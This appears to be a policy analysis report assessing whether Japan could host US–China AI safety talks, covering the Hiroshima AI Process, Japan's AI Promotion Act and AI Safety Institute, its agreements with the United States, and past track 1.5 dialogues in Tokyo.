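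The second meeting took place at the same hotel on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026) puts attendance at 190 people from 35 countries and regions, including Brazil, so about half of the members came. Nine countries sent ministers, five of them from Southeast Asia or Japan, but the United States did not. Participants split into four rooms for about three hours to discuss AI governance and practical uses of AI. The moderators came from the OECD, the World Bank, the University of Tokyo and Singapore's media and technology regulator.

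At the end, Japan announced an action plan for the coming year. The plan lists projects that governments, companies and other organisations have volunteered to run (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Some are workshops on the OECD's principles and the reporting framework. The World Bank and Japan are offering courses on AI skills and infrastructure, and Singapore is planning sessions on the safety of chatbots and the risks of AI agents. Many of the companies' entries describe work they already do. Autodesk, for example, mentions the 40-odd "transparency cards" it has published about AI features in its design software.

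SaferAI, a European non-profit, planned the project closest to the concerns of US–China safety talks, a workshop for researchers on modeling large-scale risks to society from frontier AI. Most of the rest of the plan is about helping countries adopt AI responsibly.

The two meetings are some evidence of Japan's ability to host. Japan brought officials from dozens of countries to Tokyo twice in just over a year, and it intends to hold meetings about once a year. It can clearly organise a recurring series, and respected international bodies are willing to co-host. But everyone who came supported the process, so Japan did not have to reassure a delegation that was suspicious of it. Officials presenting their own policies to foreign governments and companies also have little reason to be candid about their failures.

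### The "bridge-weaving" argument

Takemi describes what Japan did as "bridge-weaving diplomacy" in an article for the *Journal of Digital Media & Policy*, based on official sources, interviews and events from 2023 to 2025. Working with the other G7 members, Japan first "bridged" the group's different approaches to produce the Hiroshima process. It then tried to "weave" this consensus into a more inclusive framework through the Friends Group and its work with ASEAN, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. She presents Japan as a middle power (a state that can influence international rules but cannot set them alone) that helped keep those rules from fragmenting.

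The first half of the argument holds up well. G7 members disagreed about how to regulate AI but settled on a common text within months. The second half is also right but limited. The growth of the Friends Group is weak evidence that governments have changed their policies, because they can join without doing so.

Neither the Hiroshima AI Process nor Japan's AI partnerships in Asia is evidence that Japan can bridge the differences between the United States and China. The G7 members disagreed mainly about whether rules should be binding, and a voluntary text with room for national differences could accommodate that. China and the United States disagree about much more, including who should write the rules. Takemi makes the narrower argument that Japan can strengthen the legitimacy of a model based on liberal-democratic principles, which may conflict with approaches that emphasise state sovereignty.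 Japan would be on the liberal-democratic side of that conflict.

CSIS, another supporter, argued that the G7 has an advantage over the United Nations and the international AI summits because it is a group of democracies and can concentrate on common values such as human rights. That may make the process more coherent, but it also makes it less suitable as a meeting point with China. Callegari and Alaamer of the World Economic Forum are more optimistic. In *Diverging paths to AI governance*, they argue that the Hiroshima process offers "common ground" between national systems. They include China in their comparison and describe its approach as registration, security reviews and control of content. However, their example of practical cooperation is ASEAN, and they do not explain why China would take part.

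The liberal-democratic language may be less of an obstacle than it appears. Vietnam and Laos, both one-party communist states, belong to the Friends Group, so China could in principle support the spirit of the process too. The more serious problem is probably that the G7 wrote the text without China, and China is too powerful to be content with supporting other countries' rules. It has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization.

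China has supported texts on AI in forums where it has a seat. China and the G7 countries endorsed the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. In 2024 they co-sponsored two UN General Assembly resolutions on AI, one on safe and trustworthy systems and the other on helping countries develop their AI capacity, according to *AI Diplomacy* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Japan would have a better chance of bringing China in, as Taira urged, if it took the technical parts of the code, such as the list of risks to test for, to another forum for discussion without asking China to endorse the whole package.

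### AI partnerships with ASEAN, Central Asia and others

The weaving Takemi describes has gone furthest in Southeast Asia. By October 2025, eight of ASEAN's eleven members were in the Friends Group: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. On 26 October that year, Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Co-Creation Initiative at their annual summit to build what Japan calls a "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI ecosystem. Their digital ministers adopted a joint statement on the same theme in 2026.

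AI is the newest part of a relationship in which Japan has provided ASEAN with money and training for years. Each year Japan proposes a plan for digital cooperation, which ASEAN then approves, and it helps pay for joint projects through a technology fund. A centre that Japan and ASEAN run together trains officials and infrastructure operators to deal with cyberattacks.

Singapore and Japan are jointly leading the project with the most bearing on AI rules. They are comparing the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's expanded guide to AI governance, provision by provision, to see where the two match. A company that follows one could then see how much it still has to do under the other. Thailand is working with Japan, Britain and the OECD on a second workshop to test a policy toolkit for governments, and plans to collect Southeast Asian views on it.

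This is a modest form of bridging, between texts from parties that are on good terms. Experts at a track-two meeting could usefully make a similar comparison between the Hiroshima code and China's rules for generative AI, because they could do it without asking either government to change anything. Singapore might be a better partner for that than another G7 country, since it is in both the Friends Group and ASEAN and has fairly good relations with Beijing.

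Japan also brings foreign officials over to see its industry. From 14 to 20 March 2026, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs ran the AI×Trust Program for AI policy officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. They attended the Friends Group meeting and then visited companies and laboratories, including a drone manufacturer, the AI research centre of the state-backed institute RIKEN, and Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. The itinerary in the ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026) includes four pitch and networking sessions with start-ups, and lists Japan's AI Safety Institute once, as one of four research bodies represented at a lunch.

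So the programme was at least as much about selling Japanese AI as about making AI safe. The foreign ministry openly lists "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business" among the purposes of its AI diplomacy, and describes AI as a field of growing competition that directly affects national power. These aims are not unusual for a foreign ministry, but Chinese companies also want to sell technology in Southeast Asia, and Beijing could easily see Japan's partnerships there as part of that competition.

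Japan launched an AI Cooperation Partnership with Central Asia on 20 December 2025, at a summit with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan. Three of the five countries border China. The partnership extends Japan's AI diplomacy beyond the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which included none of the five in October 2025. Japanese companies have worked on a data centre project in Uzbekistan since 2021.

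Japan has also been building ties with individual countries. It agreed with India on an AI cooperation initiative in August 2025, and the two governments held their first strategic dialogue on AI in Mumbai and Bengaluru the following April. That month Japan and France also issued a joint statement that has AI safety as one of its three pillars. By contrast, the foreign ministry describes the initiative with India mainly in terms of innovation, growth and greater autonomy in AI.

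These partnerships could help Japan with a problem that Guest and colleagues raised, the shortage of leading AI experts from countries that are not American allies. Through ASEAN and its own visitor programmes, Japan now has contacts among AI officials in countries that work closely with both the United States and China. A few Malaysian, Indonesian or Vietnamese participants would make a meeting in Tokyo look less like a gathering of American allies. They would be most useful if they knew something about testing frontier models, but so far Japan has mostly shown its visitors start-ups.

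## Japan's AI law, its AI Safety Institute and its ties to Washington

Japan's AI law requires little of companies. It has no penalties, and nobody has to test a model before releasing it. The government has been reviewing the law since July 2026 because it wants to be able to evaluate the most capable models. Its AI safety institute could not yet do so in April 2026. Japan has also signed several agreements with the United States on AI and its supply chains. An American official and a Chinese state newspaper have both described the effort as directed against China, although the texts do not name it.

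### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*. In Japanese Law Translation's English text, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the Act covers any technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference or judgement. It has no separate category for frontier AI, so the same provisions apply to a company training a frontier model and a shop using a chatbot for customer service.

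Under Article 7, which sets out the main duty on companies, anyone who develops, sells or uses AI in business "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. They should also try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. The Act does not require a licence, a test before release or a report after an accident, and it sets no fine for companies that refuse to cooperate. The duty is expected to extend to foreign companies, based on parliamentary debates described in Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan*.

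Most of the Act sets out what the government should do. Article 13 requires it to issue guidelines that follow international norms, which gives the Hiroshima AI Process some indirect influence on Japanese companies. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then offers guidance and advice. It may also take "other necessary measures", which the Act does not define. A headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and chaired by the prime minister coordinates AI policy.

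The Act also commits Japan to trying to play "a leading role" in international cooperation on AI. Hosting talks would fit that aim, but so would almost any other form of AI diplomacy.

### The Basic Plans and the review of the law

The Act requires the cabinet to adopt a Basic Plan for AI. The first plan, from December 2025, was mostly about increasing the use of AI. In the draft, the government promised subsidies for smaller companies and urged managers in ministries to use the technology themselves, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety*. The government also planned to let developers collect personal data without individual consent when the purpose is to produce statistics.

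On 19 December Prime Minister Takaichi told ministers to expand the plan by the following summer, mainly by adding investment targets and a roadmap. The government gained a more urgent reason to revise it in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic at first gave only about 50 companies and organisations access to the model, because attackers could use it too.

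In June the government released the revised draft, which emphasised AI-enabled cyberattacks, with models such as Mythos in mind. The draft called for closer cooperation with foreign government agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. That could include China, which has large AI developers, but in practice Japan has so far worked on these risks with the United States and its partners.

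Takaichi's AI headquarters finalized the draft of the second plan on 10 July. Most of her remarks that day, recorded in the Prime Minister's Office's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), were about investing in robots and industrial AI. But she also announced a review of the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI. The government can ask a developer to cooperate, but the Act does not explicitly give it the right to test a model. The review could lead to a legal duty to provide access, or only to more staff and voluntary agreements.

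Progress has been slow. On 22 October Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara asked the responsible minister to continue the review and strengthen the safety institute. Kihara wanted an interim report by the end of the year on three other matters, including speeding up the use of AI, but left "strengthening AI governance" until after New Year (Prime Minister's Office, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026)). Japan will therefore probably enter 2027 with its 2025 law unchanged.

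### How the rules compare with American and Chinese ones

In Japan's Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a set of slides from April 2026, officials compared Japan's approach with those of other governments. They described the American approach as non-regulation and export promotion, the Japanese one as encouraging voluntary action, and the Chinese one as state control. These labels are crude but broadly fit the main national rules:

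| | Japan | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duties on developers** | Cooperate with government measures, with no penalty for refusing | No general AI law; models that federal agencies buy must be truthful and ideologically neutral | Register public services and control their content |
| **Testing before release** | Not required | Voluntary, under agreements with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic | Security assessment for public services that could influence opinion |
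| **State access to models** | No explicit power; depends on companies | Depends on the same agreements | Regulators can inspect services and ask about training data and algorithms |
| **Stated aim** | Be the easiest country in which to develop and use AI | Win the AI race and export American technology | Spread AI through the economy by 2035 and build global governance under the UN |

The Chinese duties come mainly from the government's interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a powerful model that a company develops only for its own use. They address political content at least as much as the dangers on the G7's list. In the United States, some states have gone further than the federal government. California passed a law in 2025 requiring the largest frontier developers to publish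 safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

The Japanese state directs companies more than the United States does and less than China does. Japan has a national AI law, unlike the United States, but it relies on advice, while China relies on registration and inspection. That might help a Japanese chair discuss regulation without defending either the American or the Chinese model. But Japan has little experience to share, since it has never had to enforce a safety rule against a frontier developer.

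American officials can examine some AI models before release because the companies have agreed to it, and Chinese officials can demand an assessment of an AI service offered to the public. Japan has no comparable arrangement. It also differs from both countries on international rules. Japan ties its domestic guidelines to norms it helped write with other governments, while the United States promotes American technology and standards abroad and China wants a new organisation based in Shanghai.

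Japan, the United States and China all want their economies to adopt AI quickly, and none has a general rule requiring frontier models to pass an independent test for catastrophic risks before companies use them. American and Chinese experts could therefore discuss how to test models without first settling whose regulation is stricter. Japan would have its own interest in these talks, because it is still deciding what powers to give its evaluators.

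### A small institute with large plans

The Japan AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 inside a public technology agency that reports to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies take part in its work, along with five research and technology bodies, according to the institute's slides (Japan AI Safety Institute (2026)). Its executive director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

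In April 2026 the institute had 31 staff, some of whom also worked for other bodies. In its slides, the Cabinet Office complained that the institute had far fewer people and far less money than its British and American counterparts. The comparison with Britain is fair, since the British institute had more than 200 staff and priority access to leading models. The comparison with the United States is less convincing, because the same slides give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) only about 30 staff, based on information from 2024. CAISI's advantage was its agreements with AI companies.

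The institute's funding is now growing faster than its staff. The government gave it ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and set aside ¥8.8 billion to strengthen it in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. Some of the ¥8.8 billion will pay for tests of Japanese-language output, guidelines for AI agents and research on robots that work alongside people, and some is for preparing the equipment the institute would need to evaluate frontier models before release.

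Officials planned for the institute to have 60 staff during fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028. Takaichi wants a team of 200, like Britain's. To add staff faster, the Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend about 13 people for a year or two, including three to work on AI security and national defence. The ruling party also wants to let the institute pay experts more than ordinary civil servants earn.

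Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledged that the AI Safety Institute lacked the resources to build its own evaluation tools or evaluate models itself, and that it did not check models for hidden backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. The institute had mostly written guides for companies, for instance on red-teaming. It also released a tool for detecting harmful output, but paid companies such as NEC to develop it. The National Institute of Informatics, a research body, produced test data that Japan shared with other countries under the safety institute's name.

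Japan has a weaker claim to technical standing than the existence of its AI Safety Institute suggests. It could recruit knowledgeable speakers from its universities and research bodies, as many countries could. But in April 2026 the institute was not ready to run a sensitive test for American and Chinese experts or referee a disagreement about results. The roadmap calls for the institute to build a test environment first and carry out evaluations later, including of whether models help people make chemical or biological weapons.

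The institute's connections to the security services could create a different problem. The defence ministry, the police and the National Security Secretariat sit on its council, and under the expansion plan the institute would share information about AI incidents with several of these bodies. That makes sense for an organisation that helps defend Japan against cyberattacks, but a Chinese scientist who described a weakness in a Chinese model there would have good reason to expect the defence ministry to hear of it. A university would be a better place for a confidential meeting.

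### Access to American models

On 29 October 2025 Anthropic signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's AI Safety Institute. The two agreed to share information about evaluating models, develop tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where the technology is going. The Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum does not include a right to test models before release. The ruling party has proposed that developers around the world commission the institute to test their models before release, and the Cabinet Office wants to start with new products from companies that have signed memorandums.

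On 12 May 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, that the Japanese government and Japanese companies would be able to use Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos within two weeks (Jiji Press, *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*, 2026). Three weeks later, on 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Katayama confirmed that these included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions (Jiji Press, *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*, 2026).

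Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) explains that the purpose of the access was to find and fix weaknesses in Japanese systems before attackers did. That is different from independently evaluating the model's risks. Still, the access is good evidence that Washington trusts Japan with sensitive technology. It also shows how dependent Japan is, since the news came from the American treasury secretary and Anthropic could choose who received the model.

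Takaichi's government plans to declare that Japan aims to rely less on other countries' AI and to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). The goal will appear in national security documents that the government is revising at the end of 2026. If Japan succeeds, it will have more expertise to offer American and Chinese visitors, but it will also compete more with both countries.

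### The international network and China's counterpart

Japan's AI Safety Institute belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that test AI or develop ways of testing it. The United States started the network, and Britain now coordinates it. In July 2026, the institute listed ten members of the network: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

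Japan leads the network's joint testing, in which institutes try out evaluation methods together. Japan's institute has run a workshop for the network and organised a side event with its Singaporean counterpart. The Cabinet Office found that the institute could not evaluate models by itself, so it has probably contributed more through organising, which is useful experience for a host, than through technical skill.

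China is not a member. Its nearest equivalent to a safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing organisations, centred on Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a prize-winning computer scientist. They seem to have the government's support, although their exact relationship with it is unclear.

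CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions, including with other safety institutes. As of June 2025 it did not test models itself, but some of its members, which include Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, did. Singer and colleagues report that members' evaluations have covered political content as well as catastrophic risks, such as whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals, although the quality of these evaluations was sometimes hard to judge.

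This makes CnAISDA an obvious source of Chinese participants for track 1.5 or track two talks. Its experts have connections to the government but are not ordinary officials, and some have publicly expressed worry about catastrophic risks. Like Japan's institute, CnAISDA relies on other organisations for much of its technical work. Japan could invite CnAISDA members to a workshop on evaluation methods without admitting China to the network.

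There is little sign that Japan intends to host AI safety talks between the United States and China. The Cabinet Office's plan for more international cooperation mentions Southeast Asia, Central Asia and the Global South, as well as the UN and the OECD. The office looked to Britain, the United States, the European Union, Singapore, Canada and South Korea for strategies to learn from. Officials also recorded a comment, made during consultation on the plan, that Japan had no forum for working out its position on international coordination, a basic need for a country that might want to bring rivals together.

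### The technology agreement and export controls

On 28 October 2025, the day before Anthropic signed its memorandum, Japan and the United States signed a broader one covering AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, fusion and space. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can leave, normally with 180 days' notice if the two cannot agree on a date.

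Japan and the United States intend to promote exports of their AI hardware, models and applications, and to encourage adoption of a "Japan and U.S.-led AI technology ecosystem". They also intend to ensure "rigorous enforcement of existing protection measures" and to strengthen measures covering critical technologies. The text does not define these measures, but export controls on chips and chip-making equipment are the most obvious candidates.

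Japan had already begun, in July 2023, to require licences for exporting 23 kinds of advanced chip-making equipment. The rule did not name China, but it followed American restrictions on similar exports to China in October 2022. The 2025 memorandum added no items to Japan's list, but it made it harder for Japan to present export controls as a technical matter separate from its relationship with Washington.

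In December 2025 the United States also changed its own policy, allowing exports of the H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, according to Real Instituto Elcano's *Pax Silica*. An ally that promises to enforce export controls may therefore find that Washington has relaxed its own. *Economic Security* (2026), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs (JIIA), says that American policy in this area has become hard for outsiders to understand and that Washington has imposed tariffs even on its friends. Japan's alignment with the United States does not mean that it can predict what Washington will do next or explain it to Beijing.

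Under the memorandum, the two countries' safety institutes are also to refocus their partnership on promoting AI innovation through a "secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem", and to work on measurement and industry standards. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025. According to Japan's Cabinet Office, CAISI now evaluates adversary countries' AI systems and looks for backdoors in them. These systems presumably include Chinese models, so Chinese experts may hesitate to discuss their models' weaknesses with CAISI's closest partner in Asia.

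### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Japan joined at the start, in December 2025. The day before the first summit, Japan signed a joint statement with the United States that called economic cooperation "an indispensable part of our Alliance cooperation" (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025)). This made AI supply chains part of the alliance's work, although they are unrelated to defending territory under the security treaty.

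The Pax Silica Declaration is mostly a list of shared beliefs. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", build trusted networks and respond to unfair trade practices. They recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies for protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Japan did not promise to ban any particular export or to stop working with any particular country.

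The American official in charge, Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs Jacob Helberg, openly linked the partnership to blocking China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, according to Jiji Press' *U.S. to Form Supply Chain Coalition with Japan, Others* (2025). Japan can take part without sharing that aim, but Beijing can hardly ignore it.

At the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, 35 governments, including Japan's, signed a statement on promoting AI innovation and cooperation (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026)). On 15 November a smaller group signed the initiative's San Francisco Declaration, which is more directly about security. The ten signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

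Under the San Francisco Declaration, Japan agreed to a common way of identifying what needs protection. This covers technology, including software, materials and know-how, that could give a hostile actor a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems. The signatories call for stronger enforcement of their national rules, propose five working groups and describe themselves as "aligned partners", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out that they did not specify how they would carry any of this out.

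Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) reported that the ten governments behind the declaration had China in mind, and that observers saw it as a message before a summit between Trump and Xi that week. A Chinese state newspaper responded by accusing the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain (Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026)). The newspaper mostly criticized the United States and did not single out Japan.

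### A disqualification or an advantage?

The case for disqualifying Japan as a host is strongest for talks on chips and supply chains. Japan has loosely promised to help the United States protect sensitive technology and sell AI that competes with China's, so it could not credibly draft a compromise on export controls or mediate a dispute about them. Chinese negotiators would reasonably assume that Tokyo had discussed any proposal with Washington first, because the two governments have agreed to coordinate on these subjects.

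But safety talks do not have to cover chips. A workshop on testing whether a model can design a pathogen would not require Japan to give up any of its commitments. The organisers would have to keep the agenda narrow, because detailed evaluation methods can reveal what a model can do, and the San Francisco Declaration covers know-how as well as hardware. Some of the most interesting technical material might therefore be off limits to both the Americans and the Japanese.

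The best reason to doubt that these agreements rule Japan out as a host is that Singapore, which Guest and colleagues give as an example of neutral ground, also signed the Pax Silica and San Francisco declarations and belongs to the same network of safety institutes. The guide dates from 2023, before any of these agreements, so Beijing may have become warier of Singapore too. But if China still accepts Singapore as a host, signing the same declarations cannot by itself disqualify Japan.

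Japan's closeness to the United States could also be an advantage. Washington might be more willing to let government scientists and company staff attend a meeting in a country it already trusts with Claude Mythos, and might worry less about a third party eavesdropping. This would matter if American anxiety about the venue were the main obstacle to talks.

American trust in Japan is probably not much of an advantage for hosting the talks. Anything American participants say in the room will reach the Chinese participants, so they will limit themselves to what they are willing to tell China, and a trustworthy host adds little protection. American confidence in Japan also cannot make up for Chinese suspicion. If anything, a public American endorsement of Tokyo as the venue would make it harder for Beijing to agree.

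The agreements are one more reason for the Japanese government to stay in the background and let a university or foundation run any such meeting. Japan's safety institute could send a specialist or two, but it should not organise it while the institute's council includes the defence ministry and its closest American partner is assessing adversaries' models.

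## Unofficial meetings held in Japan

Private bodies have brought Chinese and American experts together in Tokyo before, usually to discuss regional security rather than AI. The best recent example is the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue of 9 and 10 May 2024, a track 1.5 meeting of 65 officials, military officers and academics from the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and Japan. Ryan reported in *Northeast Asia Rivals Come Together to Discuss Geopolitical Fault Lines* (2024) that attendance was the highest in the dialogue's history.

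### The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue

The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) runs the Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue, which Susan Shirk, a China specialist, founded in 1993 when she was the institute's director. According to IGCC's *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue* (2026), the US Department of Energy supplied the initial funding, and the Carnegie foundation has given more than $3 million over the past 16 years. Japan's National Institute for Research Advancement has also contributed, and it hosted the first Tokyo meeting in May 1994. North Korea, the sixth member, has attended only occasionally.

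China has been involved in this dialogue since the planning stage and has taken part in every meeting, despite the American leadership and funding. The hosts also rotate. The first five meetings took place in California, Tokyo, Moscow, Beijing and Seoul, so no member had to accept another's territory as the permanent neutral venue.

Hosting brings a small advantage. Haggard (2024), in *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*, explains that the agenda typically includes a special session on the host country's perspectives. Because hosting rotates, each country eventually gets this session. A series of AI talks that always met in Tokyo would give it only to Japan, unless the organisers left it out.

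The dialogue is off the record. Shirk has said that officials outnumber private participants, which puts it at the official end of track 1.5. She used to tell the foreign ministry officials that the dialogue could end once their governments had a formal security forum, but they replied that they would want to keep it anyway because formal meetings were so constrained. Since 1997 a smaller group has also met to share information about defence. Each country typically sends one defence ministry official and one uniformed officer, who are joined by retired officers and scholars.

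The governments sent fairly senior officials to the 2024 dialogue at the International House of Japan in Tokyo. They included Camille Dawson, a US deputy assistant secretary of state, and Liu Xiaoming, China's special representative for the Korean Peninsula. The Chinese and South Korean nuclear envoys met privately on the sidelines. Ken Jimbo, the International House's managing director, had expected them to use a government building, but they chose one of his conference rooms. China's envoy was evidently willing to do official business at a private venue in the capital of an American ally.

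The discussion was also frank. Japan's military build-up was a central topic, and participants argued about whether the United States was pushing its partners into alliances to contain China. One Chinese speaker warned that China would go to war over Taiwan if Beijing stopped believing that peaceful reunification was possible. Others criticised American limits on China's access to technology, and an American replied that the controls were meant to stop the spread of "things that could be used against us". Ryan could publish these exchanges because the account names none of the speakers. People willing to speak this openly about Taiwan in Tokyo could probably also discuss the risks of AI models there, although technical secrets may be harder to share than political opinions.

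AI came up in at least two ways. Speakers named its governance, along with cyberspace and outer space, as an area where the United States and China could cooperate. According to Haggard, who chaired the dialogue that week, the defence group's agenda for 8 May included the growing role of AI in defence. Neither discussion led to a published proposal. The defence session was probably more substantial, but military uses of AI are a separate subject from testing frontier models, and colonels and diplomats are not the right people to compare evaluation methods.

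Earlier meetings in Tokyo are also encouraging. The dialogue returned to the city in 1997, 2002 and 2006, and the Japan Center for International Exchange (JCIE) was its Japanese secretariat in 2005 and 2006, according to JCIE's *Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue*. The April 2006 meeting drew the chief representatives from the six-party talks, the official negotiations on North Korea's nuclear programme. North Korea took part, although it has no diplomatic relations with Japan. So Japan has admitted delegates from a much more hostile government than China's when it wanted a meeting to happen.

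After Tokyo, the dialogue met at a hotel in Singapore in early September 2025. The first day coincided with a military parade in Beijing (Ryan, 2025). Ryan's *What Era Are We In?* lists one Chinese official at the meeting, the chargé d'affaires at the embassy in Singapore. The dialogue then met in Seoul from 22 to 24 July 2026. Experts from both Japan and China attended, eight months into the dispute between the two countries.

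Chinese participation in Seoul and Xi's trip to Busan suggest that an alliance with the United States does not rule out a host. Da Wei, who directs a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, counted the alliances with Japan and South Korea among America's interests in the region in an interview for IGCC's *A Sea of Uncertainty* (2026). He said a "decent peace" would have to be acceptable to both powers without fully satisfying either. If Beijing refused to send people to a similar meeting in Tokyo now, its quarrel with Japan would be a likelier reason than the alliance.

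What the dialogue has achieved is less clear. It served as a model for the six-party talks and filled the gaps between their rounds, but those talks collapsed and North Korea now has nuclear weapons. Shirk opened the Seoul meeting by recalling that one of its main aims had been to prevent two hostile blocs from forming. "But it looks like we do have two hostile blocs," she said (Shingler, *Rival Blocs?*, 2026). She still thinks lasting relationships between individuals can reduce uncertainty. Her colleague Tai Ming Cheung puts more weight on long-term forces that are difficult to change. Even if Shirk is right, a series of AI talks could run for years before it affected either government's actions.

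### The Tokyo–Beijing Forum

The Tokyo–Beijing Forum has discussed AI far more regularly, but without the Americans. The Genron NPO, a Japanese think tank, has organised it every year since 2005 with a state-run Chinese publisher, now called the China International Communications Group. More than 400 people from politics, business, universities and the media came to Tokyo for the December 2024 forum, according to PR Newswire's *20th Beijing-Tokyo Forum opens in Tokyo* (2024). Japan's foreign ministry and China's State Council Information Office supported it.

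The Genron NPO's *Opening Ceremony Report* (2024) describes a forum with considerable official involvement. Japan's foreign minister spoke in person and China's sent a video message. Because of the pandemic, the forum had not met in person in Tokyo for six years. The organisers signed an agreement to continue it for another ten years, with the Chinese ambassador among the witnesses.

The forum has a session on the digital economy, and AI is now a regular subject there. Twelve Chinese and Japanese experts took part in 2020 and found some common ground, according to PR Newswire's *China and Japan Conducted Genuine Discussions on Digital Economy*. The 2021 session covered AI by name and "reached consensus", according to Science and Technology Daily's *Extensive Cooperation between China and Japan in Digital Society and AI* (2021). In 2022, the forum met online, and the subject was common norms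 for a digital society.

In October 2023 the session took place in Beijing, with speakers from companies such as the Chinese AI developer SenseTime and Japan's NTT Data. They raised the issues of misinformation, unemployment, privacy and intellectual property. Gong and Zhong reported in *AI Governance Should Conform to Human Values* (2023) that participants agreed AI should be "people-oriented". This added little to the "human-centred" language both governments had accepted at the G20 four years earlier.

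Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre that Da Wei directs, went further and suggested that China and Japan draw up principles for developing and governing AI that would suit East Asia. The forum's participants would set up a working mechanism and send a proposal to policymakers in both countries. He was still suggesting this in 2023, so the "consensus" of earlier years had probably not produced a joint text on AI.

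The December 2024 session in Tokyo does not seem to have produced one either. Gao Shaolin, an adviser to a Peking University centre on AI and law, proposed more exchanges on legislation and joint research on technical standards. Fumihiko Kamio of the Nomura Research Institute wanted governments to avoid rules that would hold back productivity. Xu Zhilong, the editor-in-chief of Science and Technology Daily, promoted China's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Zhong and Li (2024) in *Beijing-Tokyo Forum Discusses Building a Digital Future for All*.

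These accounts come mostly from Xu's newspaper, which belongs to the Chinese state and co-sponsored the 2022 session, as it disclosed in Science and Technology Daily's *Exploring Common Norms of Digital Society Between China And Japan* (2022). It therefore had good reason to stress agreement and Chinese proposals. Still, little of the reported discussion was about catastrophic risks. Speakers mostly treated AI as an economic and ethical question, which is natural at a forum on the digital economy but would do little to help American and Chinese experts address dangerous capabilities.

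Less than a year after the ten-year agreement, the Chinese organiser asked to postpone the forum, shortly before it was due to meet in Beijing for three days from 22 November 2025. In its letter, the organiser cited Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about a possible conflict over Taiwan, which it called provocative, and complained that she had not retracted them. Yasushi Kudo, who heads the Genron NPO, said that the forum had never been cancelled before, even when relations were strained, according to The Japan Times (2025). The two organisers had also failed to publish their annual opinion poll on time.

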